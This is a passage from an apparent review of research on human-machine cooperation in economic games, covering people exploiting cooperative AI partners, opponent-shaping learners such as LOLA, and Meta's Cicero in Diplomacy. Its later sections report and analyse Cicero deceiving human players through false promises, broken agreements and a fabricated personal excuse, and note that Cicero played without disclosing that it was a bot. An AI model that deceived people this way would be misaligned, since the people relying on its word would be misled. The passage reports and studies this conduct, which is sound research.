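In nine experiments, 1,975 people in the United States each played one game, once, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. Playing only once removes the concern for reputation that complicates repeated games. Participants received $0.50 plus a bonus of two cents a point, up to $2. They also had to predict what their partner would do. The researchers told them truthfully whether the partner was a person or an AI, and said that the AI was being developed to be sensitive to outcomes in the way people are. In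 fact, the AI cooperated at random, as often as the human players in the same role.

Three of the games require both players to choose at the same time. The first number in each pair is the participant's payoff.

| Game | Both cooperate | Participant cooperates alone | Participant defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70, 70 | 0, 100 | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |
| Chicken | 70, 70 | 20, 100 | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |
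| Stag Hunt | 100, 100 | 0, 50 | 50, 0 | 50, 50 |

The fourth is the Trust game, in which the players move in turn. The first mover can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second mover. If trusted, the second mover either shares, which gives each player 70, or takes 100 and leaves the first mover with nothing.

The next table compares what people did with what they expected.

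| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first mover | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second mover | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The Trust game gives the clearest result. First movers take a risk, so distrust of machines would show up in their choices, but they trusted the AI as often as they trusted people. Second movers take no risk, because their partner has already cooperated. They repaid humans 75 per cent of the time and the AI only 34 per cent.

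Chicken provides another test, because two defectors get nothing, so distrust should make people more cooperative. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns an average of 70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 50*p* and defecting earns 100*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* is below 0.4. People who thought the AI likely to defect should therefore have cooperated, but cooperation dropped from 69 to 56 per cent.

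The Stag Hunt results rule out the wish to beat a machine as an alternative motive. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperator finishes 50 points ahead of them but earns 50 fewer than by cooperating. People who cared mainly about outdoing the AI would have accepted this loss, but few did. The difference between 86 and 80 per cent could be due to chance.

Even among people who expected their partner to cooperate, fewer cooperated with the AI than with a human. In the prisoner's dilemma, 54 per cent cooperated with the AI and 71 per cent with a human. In Chicken, the rates were 57 and 73 per cent. The effect therefore also differs from ordinary prejudice against outsiders, which in earlier experiments came from expecting them to cooperate less.

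The evidence is much stronger for the Trust game than for the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the overall gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken would narrowly fail to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, while the gap in the Trust game would still be clearly significant.

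Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, found a similar pattern in a prisoner's dilemma with 402 people, though a study that measured only cooperation rates could have missed it. Participants cooperated 50.7 per cent of the time with partners labelled as human and 47.8 per cent with partners labelled as AI, a difference that was not significant. But their reasons for defecting differed. When participants defected, they expected their partner to cooperate in 29.9 per cent of cases if it was labelled as human and 41.1 per cent if it was labelled as AI.

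Exploitation therefore made up about 15 per cent of all choices with human partners and 21 per cent with AI partners. Defection by people who expected their partner to defect fell from about 35 per cent with humans to 31 per cent with AI, so the overall defection rate was nearly the same. Participants exploited AI partners labelled as female more than any others, and showed a weaker form of the same bias towards human partners labelled as women.

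### What guilt adds

Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game to remove an ambiguity in the Trust game, where the first mover may not be acting out of kindness. A first mover who expects the second mover to share earns more by trusting (70 points instead of 30), so the second mover may not feel that exploiting this trust repays a favour with harm.

The game has up to three decisions. Player one either ends the game or lets it continue. Player two then faces the same choice but cannot gain by continuing, so continuing is purely a favour to player one and puts player two's own payoff at risk. If both continue, player one either splits the reward, two stars each, or takes four stars and leaves player two with nothing. Each star was worth $0.50.

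At the first decision, 86 per cent of participants continued with a human partner and 91 per cent with an AI, so most expected kindness from both. After receiving a favour, 43 per cent returned it to a human and 22 per cent to an AI. Those who took everything from an AI also reported much less guilt than those who took everything from a person.

Guilt could explain the behaviour if people weigh it against what they stand to gain. A second mover in the Trust game gains 30 points by defecting, so someone for whom the guilt would outweigh 30 points shares instead. If taking from a machine causes no guilt, only other motives can stop that person from defecting. The researchers asked about feelings after the choice, so their data can't prove that anticipated guilt influenced it. But the comparison probably understates how much more guilt people feel about exploiting a human than a machine. Those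 who would have felt worst about exploiting a human were presumably the least likely to do it, so they were missing from the defectors who answered the question.

Karpus and colleagues also suggest a reason that has less to do with feelings. When a person cooperates, others may see an inner compromise between selfish and shared interests, and think they should make a similar sacrifice in return. A machine that cooperates appears merely to follow its programming, so people may think that it has given nothing up and that they owe it nothing. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this possibility as people giving a cooperative machine a weaker claim to fair treatment in return.

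### Japan

If guilt matters, people should exploit machines less where they feel guilty about doing so. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They translated the original instructions and compared their results with the American results.

| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
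|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second mover cooperated | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The Japanese participants also felt worse about taking advantage of the AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, those who had exploited it rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 in the United States. They were angrier and more disappointed, and less happy with their winnings.

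Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that people in Japan would also exploit machines, though possibly less, so they were not looking for this result. In their summary, they call the effect "absent in Japan", which is too strong. Among all the people who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69 per cent cooperated with humans and 61 per cent with the AI. That eight-point gap could be chance or a weaker form of the same effect. The researchers have better evidence, mostly from the Trust game, that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. A comparison of only two countries cannot show which cultural difference is responsible, but it does show that exploiting cooperative machines is not a fixed human reaction.

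### Who receives the machine's earnings?

The American participants may have had a simpler reason to feel no guilt. The instructions for the main 2021 experiments explained that "your points" would become money but did not mention what happened to the AI's points. Participants could easily conclude that taking the AI's points hurt nobody.

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments with machine partners and found no information about the machine's earnings in 132 of them. They then tested whether this information matters in an online study with 1,198 people, 899 of whom made decisions. Some played a dictator game, in which one person chooses how to divide money with a passive partner. Others played a game in which the partner first made a kind or an unkind move. Each made 30 choices between a selfish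 and a more generous option.

| Partner | Who received the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Not stated | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Having a human receive the machine's earnings closed about 60 per cent of the gap between a person and a machine with unknown earnings. The rest remained, even though a human got the money whether the partner was a person or a machine.

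The researchers also estimated how much weight people give to a partner who has less than they do. In their model, a person who is ahead values an outcome at

(1 − β) × own payoff + β × partner's payoff.

Raising the partner's payoff by £1 adds β to this value, and giving up £*x* subtracts (1 − β)*x*, so the person is willing to give up at most β / (1 − β) pounds. For human partners β was 0.35, or a little over 50 pence. For machines with a human beneficiary it was about 0.24, or just over 30 pence. For the other machines it was close to zero, and people did not repay those machines for kind moves either.

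When the instructions didn't say who received the machine's money, people tended to believe what suited them. Among participants who had just played under these instructions, 41.9 per cent thought that nobody received it. Von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play and had nothing to gain, and only 18.2 per cent of them thought so. The players may have formed the belief to justify a selfish choice they wanted to make, or settled on it afterwards when asked. Either way, selfish play against a machine doesn't show that people had honestly concluded it would harm nobody.

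Two other studies suggest that having a human beneficiary makes less difference. In some of their follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and second movers in the Trust game still exploited it. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. People cooperated less with the agent than with other people, and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

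Differences in design explain most of this disagreement. An unnamed institution is a much vaguer victim than another participant, and Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that money for an institution is not the same as money for a particular person. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compared human partners with agents that worked for humans, but had no group whose agents worked for nobody, so they could show that a gap remains but not whether having a beneficiary narrows it. Von Schenk and colleagues had all three groups and found that a beneficiary narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it. The three studies are therefore compatible. People are more generous to a machine when a human benefits, especially when it is clear who that person is, but they are still less generous than they are when dealing with a human directly.

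Studies of single encounters disagree. When people played the prisoner's dilemma once, Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues in Spain found no difference between human and artificial partners, whereas Karpus and colleagues found a gap of 13 points in the United States. The results may differ because the American gap was statistically fragile, because the participants came from different populations, or because the agent acted on a human's behalf only in the Spanish experiment. The Spanish result agrees with the disclosure experiment, in which the gap was absent in the first round and appeared in later rounds. In a repeated game, people can see a partner cooperate and then decide whether to take advantage.

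These findings suggest an honest alternative to concealment, in which a machine could disclose that it is a machine and also say whose money or time is at stake. The advice that failed in 2019 appealed to people's own interest, whereas this disclosure would tell them about someone else's. Nobody in these studies tested this approach in a long game with a learning program such as S++, so it is only a promising guess.

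### A robot that did not hide

People's attitudes are not the only obstacle to cooperation. In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020), 45 people played 15 rounds of the Block Dilemma, a version of the Block Game from 2018, with a robot called Tibor. Nobody could mistake Tibor for a person, since it had an arm to move the blocks and a screen for a face. It chose its moves with S#, the version of S++ that talks.

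When the robot Tibor stayed silent and kept a blank face, the players cooperated in about a quarter of the rounds. When it announced its plans and what it expected of its partner, the rate more than doubled. Expressing feelings and showing attention also raised cooperation, even when it announced no plans. Announcing plans raised people's average earnings from $0.46 to $0.76 a round and the robot's from $0.76 to $1.04. An openly artificial partner can thus win cooperation if people understand what it proposes.

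The robot still came out ahead, and it was not especially benevolent. In 12 of the 22 games in which it could announce plans, Tibor proposed that it always get the squares, the most valuable set. People made the same demand for themselves in four of those games.

To find out whether people had resisted Tibor because it was a robot, the researchers put a human in its place. Ten more participants played in silence with a person who, unknown to them, took every move from S#. The results were similar to those with the silent robot. These pairs fought far more than ordinary human pairs, and the participants earned only about half as much. Whiting and colleagues conclude that the robot's strategy caused most of the trouble. Silent human pairs settled for two moderate sets, a safe choice. S# tried either to take turns with the squares, which is riskier, or to keep them for itself, and without talking,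 its partner could not tell which.

This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that a disguise raises cooperation, because ten people are too few to detect an effect of ten percentage points and the games differ. In the prisoner's dilemma everyone can see what the fair deal is, so a program's identity can affect whether people cooperate. In the Block Dilemma people and S# had different deals in mind, and a disguise could not resolve that disagreement. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) replaced human opponents with algorithms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that both the type of opponent and its strategy influenced cooperation.

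### Is it wrong to exploit a machine?

Calling this behaviour exploitation suggests that someone suffers from it. In a single Trust game with an AI whose points are worth nothing to anybody, the second mover chooses between $2.00 and $1.40. Sharing costs her 60 cents and benefits no one. The payoff table shows a social dilemma, but payoffs are supposed to represent what the players value, and the AI may not value anything. If so, taking the $2.00 is sensible, and Karpus and colleagues accept that exploiting a machine without feelings may often be rational. On this view, a theory has to explain why some people share with such a machine, rather than why others don't.

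That defence depends on nobody being harmed, which is rarely true outside the laboratory, where machines usually earn money or save time for a company or a person. Someone who cuts in front of an empty self-driving car may delay the owner waiting for it and the drivers behind. The defence is also easy to abuse, since players were more than twice as likely as uninvolved readers to believe that the machine's money went to nobody. And it covers only some of the behaviour, because people who withheld cooperation from S++ for 50 rounds tended to earn less themselves.

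A person who gains by exploiting a learning machine can also harm the people who deal with it later. Karpus and colleagues point out that such machines may learn to predict little cooperation from people and offer less in return. The falling aspiration level of S++ is a small example.

Groups can waste a cooperative machine's help in a different way. *The art of compensation* describes an experiment on collective risk in which a group of six had to contribute enough money to avert a shared loss. Three of the six were programs of a kind that had reliably averted the loss before. Groups with these programs succeeded no more often than groups made up only of people, but the people in them kept more money on average.

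Designers have to plan for exploitation even if no individual act of it is wrong. Karpus and colleagues warn that if companies and lawmakers advertise machines as benevolent by default, they may encourage people to take advantage of the machines. Their AI was easy to exploit because it played once and could not respond. A program that meets the same people repeatedly can make exploitation unprofitable, as the trigger strategies in S++ and S# do, but Tibor's record suggests that such a program may take more than its share.

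## 2017 to 2022: neural networks in social dilemmas and in Diplomacy

S# received the complete rules and payoffs before every game. People who share a pasture or merge into traffic don't, and they have no single action called "cooperate". They cooperate through hundreds of small movements, and a newcomer has to learn how to do so as well as when. From 2017 on, researchers studied such situations with neural networks, formulas with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training changes step by step. A network can work from a picture of a simulated world, while a Q-learner's table would need a separate row for every possible picture.

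### Apples and wolves

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built two games that pose social dilemmas. In Gathering, two players on a small grid collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back a set time after it is collected. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to yourself. The researchers treated frequent firing as defection and leaving the other player alone as cooperation.

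Each player was a Q-learner with a neural network in place of the table. It saw only the part of the grid around it, and it treated the other player as part of the environment. After 40 million steps of training, the players fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time, and they mostly left each other alone if apples were plentiful. When the rate of firing changed during training, it almost always rose.

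To compare this with the older games, the researchers trained some players to be peaceful and others to be aggressive, paired them in every combination, and put the average results in a two-by-two table. They call a world a sequential social dilemma if its table shows a social dilemma, in which greed or fear gives players a reason to defect. Most of the Gathering settings that qualified were prisoner's dilemmas. Against an aggressive opponent, an aggressive player gets some time alone with the apples because the two keep knocking each other out, while a peaceful player gets none.

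In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are that close. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for capturing together or the distance was larger. Some met first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Depending on the settings, the payoff table was a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or a Stag Hunt.

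The payoff tables for Gathering and Wolfpack can therefore look the same, but players with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. A larger network can learn harder behaviours, and hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

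In the theory of repeated games, patience makes cooperation possible, but in both of these environments the players that gave more weight to the future defected more. Knocking out a rival in Gathering takes time now and brings more reward later, so a patient learner is more likely to learn to do it. Such a learner could also have gained from a lasting peace, but it treated the other player's behaviour as fixed and probably never learned that the other might respond to restraint with restraint.

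The peace among players with plenty of apples is weak evidence of cooperation for a similar reason. When apples grow back faster than anyone can collect them, players give up nothing by leaving each other alone. Pant and Yu list later environments in this line of research, including Cleanup, where players have to provide a public good, and Harvest, where they can ruin a shared stock.

### Anticipating how the partner will learn

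Independent Q-learners tend to end up defecting because each treats the other as fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed LOLA, a learner that takes the other's learning into account.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two players' parameters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma each player has five, namely the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. Let V₁ be player 1's expected total payoff, which depends on both θ₁ and θ₂. The gradient ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which a small change in player 1's own parameters raises V₁ fastest. An ordinary learner takes a step of size η₁ in that direction:

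θ₁ ← θ₁ + η₁ ∇₁V₁

LOLA assumes that the partner is about to take such a step too, Δθ₂ = η₂ ∇₂V₂, and tries to raise the payoff it will get afterwards. For a small step, that payoff is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁.

Player 1 can influence Δθ₂, because the partner's best direction depends on how player 1 plays. This adds a term to the update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + η₁ ∇₁V₁ + η₁η₂ (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

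The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much player 1 gains when the partner's parameters change, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 1's parameters alter the direction of the partner's next step. Their product moves player 1 towards strategies under which the partner learns to act in player 1's interest.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues' method teaches reciprocity. They used a version in which each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone cooperator loses 3 and a lone defector loses nothing. Whatever the partner does, a player who cooperates loses 1 point more than by defecting and saves the partner 2. Suppose a player cooperates with probability *p* if the partner has just cooperated and *q* if the partner has just defected. By cooperating now, the partner loses 1 point but can expect to save 2(*p* − *q*) in the next round. The researchers discounted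 each later round by a factor of 0.96, so the partner gains from cooperating if 0.96 × 2(*p* − *q*) is more than 1, which requires *p* to exceed *q* by more than about 0.52.

An ordinary learner whose partner does not yet reciprocate lowers both *p* and *q*, because its update reflects only the point it loses by cooperating. LOLA's extra term adds the benefit of a wide gap between *p* and *q*, which pushes the partner's next step towards cooperation. LOLA therefore raises *p* and keeps *q* low, and at *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 it plays tit for tat.

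Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners lost an average of 1.06 points a round, close to the 1 point they would each lose if both always cooperated, while pairs of ordinary learners lost 1.98. The researchers put the probability of playing tit for tat at 81 per cent for LOLA learners and 21 per cent for ordinary learners. In a separate comparison, they paired the two types with each other.

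| Pair | Average loss of the first | Average loss of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| LOLA and ordinary | 1.28 | 1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 1.04 | 1.04 |

A learner does better by switching to LOLA, whether its partner is an ordinary learner or also uses LOLA. Against an ordinary learner, LOLA gains 0.72 points a round over mutual defection and its partner gains 0.46. The partner does better than it would with another ordinary learner but gains less than LOLA, much like the adapting victims of Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies. A version that looks further ahead, by expecting its partner to use LOLA, brings no improvement. It loses 1.17 points a round against LOLA, which loses 1.14, so both do worse than two plain LOLA learners.

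LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player move around picking up coins of both colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but when a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. If both players take every coin they can, their average score is zero. Ordinary learners played this way, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA players picked up were their own colour.

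### What a learning-aware program has to know

LOLA's extra term requires the partner's parameters, which a stranger would not share. When Foerster and colleagues had players in the Coin Game estimate these parameters from past moves instead, the share of coins players collected that were their own colour fell from about 80 to about 60 per cent. Indiscriminate play would give 50 per cent. LOLA also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong even when both players use LOLA. Each then calculates its updates as if it could shape the other without being shaped in return, which the paper calls "arrogant" behaviour.

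People fit LOLA even less well, since they have no parameters to read and do not learn by small gradient steps. LOLA also learns slowly. In the version for larger worlds, the players updated their strategies only after each batch of 4,000 games, so in one encounter with a person, such a program would play whatever strategy training had produced. S++, by contrast, can change its strategy within a few dozen rounds.

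Later methods need less information. *LOQA* (2024) assumes that the partner, like a Q-learner, favours actions with high estimated values, and infers the partner's likely strategy from estimates of those values. After 7,000 training iterations, its players had learned something close to tit for tat. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) treats the partners' learning as part of the environment, so influencing them becomes an ordinary problem of earning more reward. This works if only one player knows that the others learn. The paper describes that condition as unrealistic, so it also studies players who all try to shape one another.

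A method called Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the second-order term with something much simpler. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the player's average play in that situation. With a single partner, the program learns from the following quantity instead of its own advantage alone:

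own advantage now + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × partner's advantage now

Here γ is the discount per round and β sets how much the partner's side counts. If recent play has gone well for the program, the sum is positive and training favours actions that are good for the partner. If it has gone badly, the sum is negative and training favours actions that hurt the partner. The formula thus expresses reciprocity as a product of two numbers. It also works with more than two players and with players who see only part of the world. The program no longer needs access to its partner's internal workings, but it still has to estimate what is good for the partner, as S# did from the payoff table.

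### Unfamiliar company

An agent can do well with the partners it trained with and badly with everyone else. To measure this, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, created a suite of more than 80 test scenarios covering social dilemmas, reciprocity, resource sharing and the division of tasks. Developers first train a group of agents in one of the suite's worlds. The test then places members of that group in the same world with strangers, without letting them practise together. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that because the agents already know the world, a drop in their results must come from playing with strangers.

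Designing the strangers by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers trained them as well. Standard learning methods had weaknesses that did not show in their training scores. Because the strangers are programs, a good result does not show that a learner would work well with people.

### Seven players and one winner

Players of the board game Diplomacy spend most of their time negotiating, which none of the learners described so far had to do. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 regions. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright.

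Before each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, and then they all submit their orders at once. A unit can hold its place, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. If two units contest a region, the one with more support gets it, and if their support is equal, usually neither moves. A player can therefore make little progress against a competent neighbour without an ally's support. But no agreement is binding, and a player can also capture an ally's centres to reach the 18 needed to win.

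Most games of Diplomacy end without an outright winner. In the league where Meta, the company that owns Facebook, tested its program, games stopped after a fixed number of turns, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. If two allies finish with 12 and 10 centres and three other survivors have 6, 4 and 2, the allies' shares are 48 and 33 per cent. If the leader seizes two of the ally's centres on the last turn, the leader's share rises to 62 per cent and the ally's drops to 20. Because everyone knows when the game will end, the ally cannot threaten to retaliate later.

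The seven players' shares add up to 100 per cent, so the group as a whole cannot gain, but any two players can gain at the expense of the other five. Diplomacy is therefore a mixed-motive game for each pair, which is why programs cannot learn it just by playing against themselves. Meta's researchers had used this method to train a program that was better than people at a two-player version without talk. It did poorly in games with several human players because its habits did not match what people expect from an ally.

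### How Cicero plans and talks

In December 2022, Meta's team described Cicero, the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*). A planner chooses Cicero's moves, and a language model writes messages to the other players based on those moves.

The team trained Cicero's language model, which had 2.7 billion parameters, on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games that people had played online. On its own, such a model would only imitate what people say, whether or not it suited Cicero's plans. The team therefore labeled every training message with an intent, meaning the moves that the sender and the recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. A second model inferred these intents, and the team trained it only on exchanges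 in which the players did not appear to be lying. The language model thus learned to write messages that fit a given intent. For example, if the intent is to move into Bulgaria with Italy's help, it might ask Italy for that help.

During play, the planner supplies the intent, which consists of a move for Cicero and a move for the recipient of the message. Cicero's move is the one it actually means to make in the current turn. For the recipient, Cicero considers the moves that player is likely to accept and picks the one that is best for Cicero. Experts judged messages in 126 situations and found that 93 per cent of Cicero's were consistent with its plan, compared with 76 per cent of those from a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

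**Plans close to human play.** To plan, Cicero has to predict six people. Pure imitation of past games is fragile, and pure calculation assumes partners who behave like no human. Cicero combines them in a method called piKL. It assumes that players want a high value but also stay near a typical human strategy, which leads to this rule:

chance of an action ∝ human chance of the action × exp(value of the action / λ)

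The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and λ sets how much weight human habit gets. Suppose people choose action A 80 per cent of the time and action B 20 per cent, although B is worth one unit more.

| λ | Predicted chance of B |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 97% |

The "human chance" depends on the conversation as well as the board, so messages can change Cicero's predictions. In an example from the paper, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85 per cent probability that England will withdraw, and pulls its own fleet back. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90 per cent probability, sends its fleet against Edinburgh and leaves its armies on the coast to defend. If England accepts but asks France to move its armies out of two coastal regions, Cicero withdraws the fleet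 but keeps its armies on the coast. Cicero estimates whether the sender of a message would gain by acting differently, much as S# ignores proposals that would leave it with too little, and does not try to decide whether the message is a lie.

Cicero applied the same rule during self-play training, which kept its play compatible with how people usually play. It chose its final move with a very small λ, so it could depart from how people usually play when that was a mistake.

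Cicero's language model still made errors, so each message had to pass several filters. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and caught 83 per cent of it in a small test. Another filter removed messages that did not fit the intent. A third estimated how the other players would react and removed messages that would lower the value of Cicero's planned move. Without this third filter, a program whose messages always reflected its real plans would also reveal its attacks to their targets.

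### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average share of the score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. An even split among the seven players would have given each 14.3 per cent. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

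Cicero's opponents did not know that it was a program. The website mentioned in general terms that it took part in AI research, and Meta informed the players afterwards. One player had suspected that an account was a bot, but nobody raised this during a game. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the team wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and feared that disclosure would make the comparison unfair. In an earlier experiment in which players could not talk, several had tried to find the bot so they could attack it.

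Bakhtin and colleagues present Cicero's result as a step beyond chess, Go and poker, where talking has no value. This is fair as a measure of playing strength. Cicero did well in a game where nobody advances without help, against people who could choose whom to help. It also negotiated in free-form language, while S# had only a fixed list of phrases. But Cicero was built for a single game and needed a large record of human play, whereas S# could start on a new game from its rules alone.

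The score is also a poor measure of cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a program that averages 3 points has usually helped its partner average 3 as well. But in Diplomacy every point comes from another player, so a program could score highly by using its allies well and abandoning them at the right moment. According to the paper, Cicero considered only how its messages would affect the current turn, not its relationships over the rest of the game.

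### Was Cicero honest?

Meta's team wrote that they reached this level by controlling the dialogue so that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One of the researchers said that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute both statements in *AI Deception*. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or intentions of its own.

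In their main example, taken from a game transcript, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone moved into the North Sea. Once England felt safe, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had settled on the attack before it made the promise, so it cannot simply have changed its plans. It finished the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another case, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany an attack on England. It also broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When a player asked where it had been after it was offline for ten minutes, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

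Cicero's design helps explain such cases. The planner chose the intended moves for the current turn only. Intents for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, so Cicero could make a promise about next year without having planned to keep it. Cicero also recalculated its plan after every message, and although it slightly favoured moves that matched what it had said, nothing required it to keep an earlier promise. The remark about the girlfriend did not concern moves, so the language model was free to write what a human player might have written. The filter that withheld damaging messages also kept victims from learning about an attack, which is not a lie but helps a betrayal succeed.

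Park and colleagues selected striking passages and did not measure how often Cicero deceived people. Their examples refute the claim that it never betrayed an ally on purpose, if "on purpose" means according to a plan. They do not refute the claim that it was "largely honest", which is about frequency. But that claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because a Diplomacy player can tell the truth in hundreds of messages and win through a single false promise.

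*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies research by how far it produces deceptive systems, and judges a system by what it leads others to accept, not by what its makers intended. By that standard Cicero was deceptive, although its makers neither sought nor expected this. The paper blames the game, because Diplomacy punishes anyone who reveals hostile plans, so a program that generates talk in order to win will tend to mislead. It adds that its own method would not have flagged the project in advance.

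### When the players knew

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often Cicero and people broke their word. They ran 24 games with experienced players from Diplomacy forums. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. This time the players knew that some of the others were bots, but not which ones. They marked each message they sent as true or false, and flagged the messages they received that they thought were lies. They also entered their planned moves before each negotiation, so the researchers could see whether talking changed their plans.

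Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally strong. The result therefore shows an advantage, but a smaller one than its win count alone suggests. Cicero also held more centres on average than people who played the same country, with a lead that ranged from narrow as Italy to very large as Austria.

Cicero's messages seem to have contributed little to these victories. In 180 further games, seven copies of Cicero played each other, and only three of them could send messages. Some of these sent normal messages, some only messages about moves, and some random messages from old games. The best kind of message added 0.2 more centres than random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This weakens the case for Cicero as a milestone in communication, though not conclusively,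 because copies that plan alike may have less to negotiate than people do.

| | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that the software flagged as broken commitments | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Messages that the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | – | 7.1% |
| Suggestions that changed the recipient's moves | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

By this count, Cicero broke its word less often than people did, which supports Meta's description of it as "largely honest". But only about half of the messages the software flagged were broken commitments, and it missed general promises, such as an agreement to form an alliance. It could easily have missed deceptions like the one over the North Sea.

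People nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. They were poor at detecting lies, correctly identifying only five in 2,276 messages between humans. By their own account, they also lied more to Cicero. Deliberate lies made up 5.3 per cent of their messages to Cicero (273 of about 5,150), compared with 2.0 per cent of their messages to other people (45 of about 2,280). The researchers suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. This resembles the exploitation of cooperative machines in the Trust game, although in Diplomacy the machine was winning.

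Players also learned to recognise Cicero. On a scale where 1 means perfect identification, they scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. Cicero therefore passed as human in 2022 partly because nobody was looking for a program.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through tactics and is still weak at persuasion. Its suggestions changed people's moves half as often as suggestions from other people. Some of that gap may come from players rejecting good proposals because they thought a bot had made them. People cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, and these players were trying to spot the bots and increasingly succeeded. The study had no games in which people were unaware of the bots, so it cannot separate poor persuasion from distrust of machines.

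## 2023 to 2026: language models as players against other programs

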